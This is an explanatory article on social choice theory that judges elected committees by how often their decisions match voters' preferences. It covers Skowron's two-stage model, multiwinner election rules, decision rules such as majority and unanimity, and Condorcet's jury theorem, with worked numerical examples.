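# Judging elected committees by how often their decisions match voters' preferences

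## Voters, committees and the decisions that follow an election

Parliaments, faculty councils, supervisory boards and trade-union executives all work in roughly the same way. A large group of voters picks a small committee to make decisions on everyone's behalf. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, offers several ways to judge such a committee. One is to measure how often its decisions match what each voter wanted.

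### Two stages

Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, gave this idea a formal shape, which he called the voting committee model. It has two stages:

- **The election.** Voters choose K members from a larger set of candidates. The method that turns their ballots into a committee is the *election rule*.
- **The decisions.** The committee votes on a series of *issues*, each a yes-or-no question such as whether to lower the retirement age. The method that turns the members' votes into a decision is the *decision rule*, and the committee uses the same one every time.

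In the model, the committee votes on each issue separately, so members cannot give way on one issue to win another. Only some issues may be important to a given voter, and only those count for her. Her *satisfaction* is the probability that the committee's decision on such an issue matches her preference, or the share of these issues on which it does. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) uses much the same measure for direct votes without a committee, counting the decisions on which a voter agrees with the outcome.

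Most work on electing committees doesn't measure how often their decisions match voters' preferences. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in their textbook *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, generally assume that a voter gains whenever one more candidate she approves of wins a seat. In the two-stage model, voters value only the committee's decisions. A voter gains nothing if her favourite candidate wins a seat but loses every vote, and she is fully satisfied if she dislikes all the members but agrees with all their decisions. This is a strong assumption, since people also care about having someone like themselves on the committee.

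These voters still care about candidates, but as predictors of decisions. In *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies* (Jaworski and Skowron, 2020), each voter ranks the candidates by how many issues they agree with her on. Skowron's version allows for voters who don't know the issues in advance and have only a sense of how likely each candidate is to vote their way.

### Three decision rules

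Under *majority* rule, the committee accepts an issue if more than half of its members vote yes. Both papers keep K odd for this rule to prevent ties. Under *random dictatorship*, a lottery picks one member for each issue, and that member decides it alone. Few real bodies hold such lotteries, but Skowron points out that the rule also describes a committee whose members decide matters individually, when nobody knows in advance who will handle which matter. Under *unanimity*, the committee accepts an issue only if every member votes yes, as with a jury voting on a conviction.

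For a committee of three, the probability that it accepts an issue is as follows.

| Members voting yes | Majority | Random dictatorship | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a voter agrees with two of the three members on an issue that matters to her. She is certain to get the decision she wants under majority rule, and gets it with probability 2/3 under random dictatorship. Under unanimity, she loses if she wants the issue accepted, because the one dissenting member blocks it. If she wants it rejected, she wins, and would have won with only one ally on the committee.

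Majority and random dictatorship treat yes and no votes alike. If R(a) is the probability of acceptance when a of the K members vote yes, then R(a) = 1 − R(K − a) under both rules. Unanimity violates this condition because it favours the status quo.

There are other options besides these three. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) described decision rules by the number of yes votes they require. For a committee of three, he listed "everyone", "most of us" and "anyone". Under "anyone", the opposite of unanimity, one yes vote is enough. Random dictatorship is not on his list because it involves chance.

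### The election rules

Election rules use different kinds of ballots. On an *approval* ballot, a voter marks the candidates she finds acceptable, while a *ranked* ballot has her order the candidates from best to worst. Some rules accept any numerical scores for the candidates, and approval is the special case where every score is 1 or 0. The lowercase k in some of the rule names below stands for the committee size, K.

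| Election rule | Ballot | Who wins the seats | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | Scores or approvals | The K candidates with the highest total score | Broad support |
| Single non-transferable vote (SNTV) | First choice only | The K candidates with the most first places | Candidates with a devoted following |
| k-Borda | Ranking | With m candidates, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place 0; the K highest totals win | Broad support |
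| k-Copeland | Ranking | A candidate earns a point for each rival she beats in a head-to-head majority comparison; the K highest totals win | Broad support |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | Ranking | A candidate with a fixed quota of first places wins a seat and uses up that many ballots; if nobody has a quota, the weakest candidate drops out and her ballots pass to their next choice | Groups in proportion to size |
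| Chamberlin–Courant | Ranking or approvals | Each voter counts only the member she likes best; the committee with the highest total wins | Someone for every voter |
| Monroe | Ranking or approvals | As Chamberlin–Courant, but each member must represent an equal share of the voters | Groups in proportion to size |
| Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) | Approvals | A voter's first approved member counts 1, her second 1/2, her third 1/3, and so on; the committee with the highest total wins | Groups in proportion to size |
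| Median rule | Scores or approvals | Each voter lines the members up from best to worst and counts only the middle one; the committee with the highest total wins | Voters who have more than half of the committee on their side |

A *proportional rule* gives groups of like-minded voters seats roughly in proportion to their size. *Multiwinner Voting* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) classes Monroe as proportional but not Chamberlin–Courant, although the two rules look similar. A member elected under Chamberlin–Courant may represent half the electorate or only a handful of people, but has one vote on the committee either way.

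Four of the rules belong to one family and differ only in their weights. A voter's score for a committee is a weighted sum of the voter's scores for its K members, with weight α₁ on the highest score, α₂ on the second highest and so on. The committee with the highest total over all voters wins. Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang studied this family in general in *Finding a Collective Set of Items* (2014). For a committee of three, the weights are (1, 1, 1) for top-K, (1, 0, 0) for Chamberlin–Courant, (1, 1/2, 1/3) for PAV and (0, 1, 0) for the median rule.

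An example from Lackner and Skowron's textbook shows what the weights do. One hundred voters elect a committee of three. Sixty-six approve of a, b and c, 33 approve only of d, and one approves only of e. Three of the possible committees score as follows.

| Committee | Top-K | Chamberlin–Courant | PAV | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 198 | 66 | 121 | 66 |
| a, b, d | 165 | 99 | 132 | 66 |
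| a, d, e | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Top-K gives every seat to the largest group. Chamberlin–Courant gives each voter a member they approve of, even though this means giving a whole seat to the lone supporter of e. PAV splits the seats two to one, close to the split among the voters.

The median rule cannot distinguish between the first two committees, for a reason that matters in the two-stage model. Suppose each voter cares about one issue and approves of exactly those candidates who share her view on it. If the committee decides by majority, the 66 voters need only two members who share their views to win on the issues they care about. Giving the third seat to d does not hurt them. It gives d's 33 supporters their fair share of seats, but they still lose every vote they care about because a and b outvote d.

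The other rules need rankings. Faliszewski and colleagues use a small election with six voters, five candidates and two seats.

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | e, a, b, d, c |
| 3 | d, a, b, c, e |
| 4 | c, b, d, e, a |
| 5 | c, b, e, a, d |
| 6 | b, c, d, e, a |

Under SNTV, c wins a seat with two first places, and the other four candidates tie for the second seat with one each. Under k-Borda, b has 17 points, c has 14 and a has 11, so b and c win. The same pair wins under k-Copeland because b beats c, d and e head to head, and c beats d and e.

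Under STV, the quota here is three ballots, and nobody starts with three first places. Four candidates have a single first place each, and a tie-break decides which of them drops out. If a drops out first, voter 1's ballot passes to b. If d goes next, voter 3's ballot also passes to b, because voter 3's second choice, a, is already out. This gives b three ballots and a seat, and the ballots of voters 1, 3 and 6 leave the count. Then e drops out, voter 2's ballot passes all the way down to c, and c takes the second seat. A different tie-break could produce a different committee.

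Chamberlin–Courant elects a and c instead. It counts only each voter's preferred member, which gives a and c 21 points against 19 for b and c. Two voters rank a last, but both rank c near the top, so their low ranking of a doesn't affect the pair's score. Monroe elects the same pair, since a and c each represent three voters.

When comparing results, it matters which STV quota a paper uses and whether it finds the exact winners under the other rules. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) divides the number of voters by K + 1, rounds down and adds one, while Jaworski and Skowron divide by K and round down. With 100 voters and three seats, the first quota is 26 ballots and the second is 33. Finding the exact winners under Chamberlin–Courant, Monroe or PAV can take a computer impractically long in large elections, so researchers often use "greedy"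 or "sequential" versions, which fill the seats one at a time with whichever candidate improves the total most.

In *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, Elkind, Skowron and colleagues (2019) used simulations to test how well several of the rules meet their aims. They scattered 200 voters and 200 candidates over a plane whose two axes stood for two political questions, had each voter rank the candidates by distance, and elected 20 candidates. They ran 10,000 such elections for each of four ways of scattering the points. k-Borda consistently elected candidates close to one another in the centre, while STV spread the seats across the range of opinion.

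Averaged over all the elections, SNTV's winners matched the spread of voters very well, but in single elections they were clustered much more unevenly. With points spread evenly over a square, the number of seats per quarter of the plane had a variance of about 3.3 under SNTV and 1.0 under STV. SNTV counts only first choices, so it favors candidates who happen to have many voters and few rivals nearby. It gives small groups a chance of a seat, but does not reliably give them their share.

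### Correct answers or matching decisions

How to judge a committee's decisions depends on the question. Some questions have a *ground truth*, an answer that is correct whatever anyone prefers. For example, a defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a good jury usually gets this right. On other questions, such as what the retirement age should be, people can know all the facts and still want different things. No answer is then correct for everybody, so the remaining test is how often the committee's decisions match what the voters want.

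The older tradition is about correctness and goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785. He showed in his jury theorem that a majority of independent, fairly reliable voters is right more often than any one of them. Rae cited the *Essai* for probability assumptions much like his own, but used them to ask how often a committee member can expect to get her own way under each decision rule. Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, extended that measure to citizens who act through representatives to work out how a federal parliament should divide its seats among countries of unequal population. Skowron applied the idea to elections with individual candidates in 2015, in the first version of his paper, and found that the best election rule depends on the committee's decision rule.

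## Choosing between correctness and satisfaction as the standard

Condorcet wanted to know how likely the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is to be true. Owen, Grofman and Feld explain that he assumed an ideal standard that ranks the alternatives from best to worst, and that a "true" decision was one that picked the best alternative on offer. If such a standard exists, electing a committee means finding the people most likely to pick correctly, but if it doesn't, the best committee may consist of different people.

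### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a group that decides between two alternatives by majority vote, where one alternative is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two conditions. Each member must have the same probability of picking the correct alternative, called *competence*, and it must be above 1/2. The members must also be independent, so that if one is right, another is no more or less likely to be right. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

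1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) works through the case of three jurors, each with a competence of 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. It is also right if exactly one juror is wrong, which can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. These four cases exclude one another, so the probability that the majority is right is their sum, 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648.

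For K members with competence p, the general formula is

P(K, p) = Σ C(K, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(K − j), with j running from (K + 1)/2 to K.

Here j is the number of members who are right, and C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of K. The formula gives these values:

| Competence | 1 member | 3 members | 11 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.247 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.753 |
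| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.9997 |

Below 1/2 the effect goes the other way, and a larger group is more reliably wrong.

Real groups rarely meet both conditions. Members usually see much of the same evidence, so misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more cautious theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which competence varies from case to case but is more often high than low. Larger groups still do better, but they do not approach certainty. For example, if the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases and the wrong way in the rest, the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.8 as the group grows.

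Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is if nobody knows anything about the voters' competence. He draws each voter's competence separately from a distribution with a mean of 1/2, and proves that the majority's probability of being right almost surely does not approach 1 as the number of voters grows. This result depends on the separate draws. If all voters had the same unknown competence, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the theorem would have an even chance of holding.

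The condition of equal competence is easier to relax. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) point out in *More, better or different* that a group still becomes almost certain to decide correctly as it grows, if its average competence stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin. But adding a member no longer necessarily helps.

### Selecting experts

Romaniega Sancho gives the example of five people, two with a competence (probability of being right) of 0.9 and three with 0.6. A majority of all five is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than one of the two experts deciding alone. A committee of both experts and one of the others does better than either, at 0.918. If there is a correct answer, then, choosing a committee means deciding whom to include and how many.

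Competence can also depend on the size of the committee. Arrhenius and Markström consider a fixed budget of working time. Suppose that people start with a 0.5 probability of being right and gain 0.1 for every week they study the question. Three weeks of pay can fund one member who studies for all three weeks and reaches 0.8, or three members who study for one week each and reach 0.6. The majority of those three is right with probability 0.648. In their model, the larger committee is more likely to be right only if its members learn much faster together than they would alone.

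Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, study how many representatives a population should have. They divide the voters into groups, and each group sends one representative. The representatives decide a yes-or-no question by majority, and a tie counts as a wrong decision.

In their opening example, the voters' competence is spread evenly between 0 and 0.99. The average is just under 1/2, so a referendum among many voters almost certainly reaches the wrong decision. If each household of five instead sends its most competent member, the representatives have an average competence of 0.825, and their majority is almost certainly right.

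Larger groups can find better representatives, but they send fewer of them. Magdon-Ismail and Xia illustrate this with 2,000 voters whose competence lies between 0.44 and 0.55. If each group again sends its best member, the formulas give roughly these results:

| Group size | Representatives | Their average competence | Probability that their majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.513 | 0.79 |
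| 8 | 250 | 0.538 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.545 | 0.79 |

Groups of eight are best here. More generally, if extra representatives cost nothing, the best group size stays below a fixed limit however large the population grows, so the number of representatives should grow in proportion to the population. But if representatives are costly, and both their cost and the benefit of a correct decision grow as powers of the numbers involved, the best number of representatives grows no faster than the logarithm of the population.

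Magdon-Ismail and Xia also consider representatives who decide several issues. They show that a group can do well by choosing as its representative the member with the highest total competence across all issues, at least when the issues are independent. Choosing a representative based on one favourite issue can be disastrous.

In *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) assume the easiest case for finding experts, in which society can identify as many of its most competent people as it wants and seat exactly those. "Epistemic" here means concerned with finding the truth.

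Their argument depends on what happens when two more people join the committee. The new members correct a wrong decision only if the committee was one vote short and both of them are right, and they overturn a correct decision only if it passed by one vote and both of them are wrong. Since the next-best people in a large population are nearly as good as the existing members, adding members keeps improving decisions until the committee is large. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best size is between about 17% and 50% of the population, so the best committee includes everyone with a competence above roughly 0.83.

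Real parliaments are far smaller than this. Revel and colleagues looked at 240 legislatures and found that their size grows roughly with the cube root of the population. For a country of ten million, the cube root is about 215, while the model implies at least 1.7 million members. Revel and colleagues don't propose parliaments of that size, because cost and legitimacy matter too.

Whether a small congress of experts beats a referendum depends on the average competence in the population. If the average is 1/2 or less, any congress whose members are all above 1/2 does better. If the average is clearly above 1/2, both are almost always right in a large country. So when the average is above 1/2, a small congress has a real advantage only if the average exceeds 1/2 by very little, on the order of a tenth of a percentage point for ten million voters.

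These results about size don't automatically carry over to questions without a correct answer. Revel and colleagues contrast their model with one in which people have preferences and a lottery picks the representatives. In that model, the best size is proportional to the square root of the population.

### One competence or many agreement probabilities

If an issue has a correct answer and every voter wants the committee to reach it, a candidate votes as each voter wishes exactly when she votes correctly. A single number, her competence, therefore measures how well she represents every voter. Voters who knew these numbers would all want the same committee, apart from ties. If their ballots differ, some of them are wrong about who is competent.

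Without a ground truth, a candidate may represent one voter well and another poorly. Skowron therefore gives each pair of a voter i and a candidate c an *agreement probability*, p(i, c), which is the probability that c votes as i wishes on an issue that matters to i. With 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, the jury model needs 20 numbers and Skowron's needs 20,000. In Skowron's model, differences between ballots reflect what voters want, so averaging them away as errors would lose that information.

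The jury model is a special case of this one. Assume, as Skowron does in this part of his paper, that the members vote independently of one another on an issue that matters to a given voter. The derivation is short:

1. Under majority rule, a voter's satisfaction is the probability that more than half of the members vote her way. It depends only on her agreement probabilities with the members.
2. Suppose that all voters have the same agreement probability with each candidate, so that p(i, c) = p(c) for every voter i. All voters then have the same satisfaction.
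3. This satisfaction equals the probability that a majority is right when each member c has competence p(c), because the calculation is the same. Call it P.
4. Total satisfaction is the sum over all n voters, so it equals n × P.

With 100 voters and three committee members who are each right with probability 0.6, total satisfaction is 64.8. Since the number of voters is the same whichever committee wins, the committee with the highest total satisfaction is also the one most likely to be right.

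The reduction requires only equal agreement probabilities. A ground truth that everyone wants to reach can produce them, but they can also arise when no answer is correct. For example, a candidate might happen to agree with every voter on 60% of the issues that matter to that voter.

When voters differ in how likely they are to agree with committee members, the jury theorem can still be applied to one voter at a time. If a voter agrees with each member with probability 0.6, enlarging the committee from three members to eleven raises the probability that its decision matches her preference from 0.648 to 0.753. For a voter who agrees with each member with probability 0.4, the same change lowers it from 0.352 to 0.247. Skowron conjectures that a version of Condorcet's theorem holds for committees deciding questions that have no correct answer. Such a version would need some condition on how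 agreement is spread among the voters.

### An example where the verdict reverses

A committee of three decides by majority. There are two types of candidates, X and Z, with at least three of each.

First suppose that the issues have correct answers, and that X candidates have a competence of 0.9 and Z candidates 0.6. A committee of three X members decides correctly with probability 0.972 and a committee of three Z members with probability 0.648, so the X committee is better.

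Now suppose that the issues have no correct answers and that the numbers are the probabilities that a voter agrees with a candidate. For X candidates, this probability is 0.9 for 60% of the voters and 0.1 for the other 40%. Each voter agrees with a Z candidate with probability 0.6. The table includes the two mixed committees.

| Committee | Satisfaction of the 60% | Satisfaction of the 40% | Mean satisfaction |
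|---|---|---|---|
| X, X, X | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.594 |
| X, X, Z | 0.918 | 0.118 | 0.598 |
| X, Z, Z | 0.792 | 0.408 | 0.638 |
| Z, Z, Z | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The Z committee now comes first and the X committee last. Replacing three Z members with three X members raises satisfaction by 0.324 for each voter in the larger group and lowers it by 0.620 for each voter in the smaller one. The larger group would have to include about 66% of the voters for the X committee to tie with the Z committee.

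With eleven seats the gap is wider, with mean satisfaction at 0.600 for X members and 0.753 for Z members. Adding X members makes the larger group almost certain to beat the smaller one, so the mean cannot rise above 0.6, whereas adding Z members raises every voter's satisfaction.

In the simplest case that fits these numbers, the two groups care about different issues. For example, the larger group might care about taxes and the smaller one about schools, with X candidates reliably voting with the larger group on taxes and usually voting against the smaller group on schools. The numbers don't fit two groups with opposite views on the same issues, because a Z candidate who sided with one group 60% of the time would then side with the other only 40%.

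In this example, a majority of voters would choose the X committee over the other in a straight vote. The reversal therefore depends on adding up all the voters' satisfaction. Someone who thinks the majority should get its way will not accept the reversal.

### Which standard fits a decision

A practical test is whether voters would still disagree if they had all the relevant information. A panel that predicts global temperatures in 2100 will eventually turn out to be right or wrong, and people who knew the outcome would have no reason to disagree about it. But people could have all the relevant information about the retirement age and still disagree about what it should be.

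The test should assume complete information. Well-informed people often disagree about facts because the evidence is inconclusive, even though a correct answer may exist. It helps to ask what they would think if they agreed on the consequences of each option.

Even then, the test is not conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the correct decision on health funding would depend partly on normative facts (facts about what is good or what people ought to do). Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. If they do, one side in a fully informed dispute about values could still be mistaken. But a committee designer who cannot tell which side is mistaken has no competence figures to use.

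The question voters are answering is sometimes ambiguous. In a presidential election, it may be which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and according to the encyclopedia, each question has its own standard of correctness. Some models of proxy voting, in which people hand their votes to others, can also be read either way.

Many decisions depend on both facts and preferences. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025), all members want a good policy to pass and a bad one to fail, but they don't know which kind they are facing. A member gains u if a good policy passes and loses 1 if a bad one does. If she thinks the policy is good with probability q, and can't learn more, she favours it when q × u > 1 − q, or equivalently q > 1/(1 + u). A member with u = 1 needs to be more than 50% sure, and one with u = 1/4 more than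 80%. If both are 70% sure, they vote differently, even though they would agree if they knew the truth. Correctness is still the right standard here, but it has to account for how differently members weigh the two kinds of error.

*Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) combines the two kinds of question in another way. In some states of the world, one alternative is correct for everybody, while in others the voters disagree about which is better. Each voter has only an imprecise private signal about the true state. Odora identifies circumstances in which a majority's probability of reaching the correct decision does not approach 1, even in a very large society. A yes vote may reflect what the voter has learned about the state or what she wants, and counting votes doesn't separate the two.

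A committee may also face some issues that have correct answers and others that don't. Because the jury model is a special case of the satisfaction model, both kinds of issue can be scored on the same scale. Suppose the X and Z committees above face both kinds, and all voters want the committee to find the correct answer when there is one. Mean satisfaction with the X committee is 0.324 higher on issues with a correct answer and 0.054 lower on the others, so it is higher overall if more than about 14% of the issues have a correct answer. A modest share of such issues can therefore be enough to justify electing experts whom many voters disagree with on other issues.

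### Counting the majority's interest as correct

The jury theorem can also apply when voters' interests conflict. In one reading, discussed in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy* (Miller 1986), the correct alternative is the one that serves the majority's interest, and each voter tries to identify what is best for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "semi-epistemic" because voters judge facts about their own interests, but the collective decision is still correct or incorrect.

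Suppose an issue divides the electorate 60 to 40 and each voter recognises her own interest with probability 0.7. On average, the larger group's side gets 54% of the votes, with 42% coming from its own members and 12% from members of the smaller group who vote for it by mistake. If the electorate is large and voters make their mistakes independently, the larger group's side almost certainly wins, as the majority would have wanted, even though about 30% of voters get their own interest wrong.

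On any single issue that everyone cares about equally, the same decision is best by both correctness and total satisfaction, since siding with the majority satisfies the most people. The two standards differ in how much each wrong decision counts. Suppose 100 voters split 90 to 10 on one issue and 55 to 45 on another. A committee that sides with the majority only on the first issue satisfies 90 voters on that issue and 45 on the other, for a total of 135. One that sides with the majority only on the second satisfies 10 and then 55, for a total of 65. Each committee is correct half the time, but the first gives people what they want more than twice as often.

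A committee that always sides with the same 60% of voters also gets a perfect score under the majority reading. Calculating satisfaction for each voter shows that the other 40% never get their way.

### Misinformed preferences

Epistemic democrats, who value voting for its ability to find good answers, object to the satisfaction standard. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends the view that the purpose of voting is, at least sometimes, to identify the policy that will best promote the public good. Voters can be wrong about what a policy will do, so a committee that gives them what they ask for may leave them worse off and still score high on satisfaction.

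The size of the problem depends on how often voters are wrong. Suppose that a voter's stated preference matches what she would want with full information on 80% of issues. One committee follows her stated preferences 90% of the time. Another pays no attention to them, but works out what she would want if informed and gets it right 80% of the time. If all these errors are independent, the results are as follows:

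| Committee | Matches her stated preference | Matches her informed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows stated preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Works out informed preferences | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The first committee is better if stated preferences count, and the second is better if informed preferences count. The objection is therefore serious, because even fairly well-informed voters can be better served by a committee that often overrules them.

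The satisfaction standard can accommodate this if agreement probabilities refer to what voters would want if they were informed. The calculations stay the same. There is still no single correct answer, because informed voters can want different things. In the X and Z example, the larger group might have excellent reasons to care about taxes, and the smaller group might have equally good reasons to care about schools.

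Ballots record only what voters think now, so somebody has to estimate what they would think with better information, and that person may be mistaken or self-serving. Models that select experts have a similar problem, because somebody has to determine who is competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people are more competent than others but rejects giving them power on that basis. He argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they would rule could rightly object.

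Electing a committee avoids part of this difficulty. For example, a voter who knows little about pensions can support a candidate who shares her aims and will study the subject. If she expects to agree with most of the candidate's votes once she hears the reasons, she would give the candidate a high agreement probability in Skowron's model, and nobody else would have to decide what she ought to want.

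## Computing how often one voter gets the decision she wants

A voter may have a different agreement probability with each member of a committee, but to compare committees she needs a single number for each one. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the issues that are important to the voter and what she wants on each.
2. For every issue, find out how each member will vote, or estimate the probability that the member will vote her way.
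3. Apply the decision rule to get the probability that the committee's decision matches her preference.
4. Average these probabilities over her issues. The result is her satisfaction.

Under majority rule and random dictatorship, the third step depends only on how many members agree with her. If a of the K members do, she gets the decision she wants with probability R(a), the probability that an issue passes when a of them vote yes. This also holds when she wants the issue rejected, because both rules treat yes and no votes alike.

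### Known positions

If the candidates have declared their positions, the voter can simply count. Here she cares about five issues, and the committee has three members.

| Issue | Members who agree with her | Majority | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | A, C | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | B, C | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

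Each member agrees with her on only three of the five issues, but under majority rule she gets four of the five decisions she wants. On each of issues 1 to 3, two members agree with her and outvote the third.

The same rates of agreement can also produce worse results under majority rule. If all the members agree with her on the same three issues, her satisfaction is 0.6. If they all agree with her on two issues, and a different member is her only ally on each of the other three, it is 0.4. Under random dictatorship it is 0.6 in every case, because it depends only on the average rate of agreement. Calculating her satisfaction under majority rule also requires knowing, or assuming, how the members' votes are correlated.

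### Estimated positions

If the voter doesn't know how the members will vote, her agreement probabilities take the place of the count. When the ballots show only approvals, Skowron uses two values, a higher probability for every candidate the voter approves of and a lower one for everyone else. If the members vote independently, her satisfaction is

Σ R(a) · P(a), with a running from 0 to K,

where P(a) is the probability that exactly a members agree with her. To find P(a), take each possible group of a members. Multiply together the agreement probabilities of the members in the group and, for each member outside it, one minus the agreement probability. Then add up the results for all the groups.

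A voter might have agreement probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with three members. The probability that all three agree with her is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162. Exactly two agree if only the third disagrees (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378), only the second (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108) or only the first (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018).

| Members who agree | Probability | Majority | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
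| 3 | 0.162 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction | | 0.666 | 0.600 |

Under random dictatorship, satisfaction is simply the average of the three agreement probabilities, even if the members don't vote independently.

A committee of 51 has more than two quadrillion possible combinations of agreeing and disagreeing members, but adding the members one at a time avoids having to list them. After the first member in the example, the probabilities of zero and one agreeing are 0.1 and 0.9. After the second, exactly one agrees if the first does and the second doesn't (0.9 × 0.4), or the other way round (0.1 × 0.6), for a total probability of 0.42. A computer can repeat this step for all 51 members almost instantly.

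Majority rule gives this voter higher satisfaction than random dictatorship, but that isn't true for every voter. Suppose a voter has one perfect ally on the committee and agrees with each of the other two members with probability 0.25. Her satisfaction is 0.5 under random dictatorship and 0.44 under majority rule, because the other two often outvote her ally.

Under a unanimity rule, acceptance and rejection need separate calculations. When the voter in the table wants an issue accepted, she gets her way only if all three members agree with her, which has probability 0.162. When she wants it rejected, she gets her way unless all three disagree with her, so the probability is 0.972. If she wants acceptance half the time, her satisfaction is the average, 0.567, even though the committee rarely makes a change she wants.

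### What counts as a high score

A fair coin toss matches any voter's preference with probability 0.5. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, give a further reason to treat 0.5 as a benchmark. Every decision rule has an inverse rule, which always makes the opposite decision, and a voter's satisfaction under the two rules adds up to 1. If every voter's satisfaction is below 0.5, the inverse rule would therefore make all of them better off.

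Under unanimity, every voter can get the decision she wants less than half the time. Suppose ten people vote directly, exactly one of them objects to each proposal, and everyone is equally likely to be the objector. The objector blocks every proposal, so each person's satisfaction is 0.1, compared with 0.9 under the inverse rule. Nakada and colleagues prove that, among non-random rules, only weighted majority rules that cannot end in a tie keep at least one voter's satisfaction above 0.5 whatever the pattern of preferences. A voter may score below 0.5 because her views are unpopular, so one voter's low score doesn't mean that the rule is bad.

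Rae asked how many members of a committee should have to agree before it adopts a policy. He considered a member who does not know what issues will come up and wants to keep the committee from rejecting something she supports or adopting something she opposes. In his model, each member independently supports or opposes a proposal with equal probability.

Under these assumptions, a voter always gets the decision she wants when her vote decides the issue, and gets it half the time by chance when the other members' votes settle it. If her vote decides with probability D, she gets her way with probability D + (1 − D)/2, or (1 + D)/2. The results for a committee of five are as follows.

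| Yes votes required | Probability that her vote decides | Probability that she gets her way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4/16 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 6/16 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 4/16 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.531 |

Majority rule does best because the other four members are more likely to split evenly than to divide in any other way. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) extends the result to committees of any size. If members vote independently and future preferences are unknown, majority rule makes a typical member less likely to end up on the losing side than any other required number of yes votes, except that in a committee of even size, requiring only half the votes does equally well.

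Later proofs dropped the assumption that everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a much simpler argument for this more general result. Siding with the majority satisfies as many people as possible on each issue, so no rule can satisfy more people on average.

The voting threshold that is best for a group as a whole may not be best for an individual member. In an example from Barbera and Jackson, six members of a group of ten support change with probability 0.99 and the other four with probability 0.01. The six would do best if change required four votes, because almost every change would pass and they would be satisfied about 99% of the time. The other four would do best if it required eight, because almost nothing would pass and they would be satisfied about as often. Rae's typical member doesn't know which side she will usually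 be on, so she has no such reason to prefer another threshold.

Even under majority rule, a typical voter's satisfaction can be close to that of a coin toss. If preferences are independent and evenly split, it depends on the number of voters:

| Voters | Probability of being on the winning side |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6875 |
| 101 | 0.540 |
| 1,001 | 0.513 |

In a large group of this kind, nearly half the voters lose on each issue. An average satisfaction of 0.54 among 101 such voters is therefore the best any rule can achieve. But if 80% of voters agree on each issue, the best possible average is 0.8, and 0.54 would be poor.

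### A referendum on every issue

Barbera and Jackson's argument also provides a benchmark for elected committees. If all voters decide every issue directly by majority, the larger side always wins, so no committee can achieve higher total satisfaction if every issue matters equally to every voter.

Suppose that 100 voters split 60 to 40 on one issue, 70 to 30 on another and 55 to 45 on a third. Referendums satisfy an average of 61.7 voters per issue, which is the maximum possible. A committee that sides with the majority on only the first two issues satisfies an average of 58.3. Its mean satisfaction of 0.583 is about 95% of the maximum.

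The limit applies to the total over all voters, so some voters may do better under a committee than under referendums. Even with a referendum on every issue, most voters can lose on most issues (Anscombe's paradox). *Representative Committees of Peers* (2020) measures a voter's dissatisfaction by the number of issues on which she disagrees with the outcome. It points out that majority voting by the whole population always gives the lowest total dissatisfaction but places a huge burden on voters.

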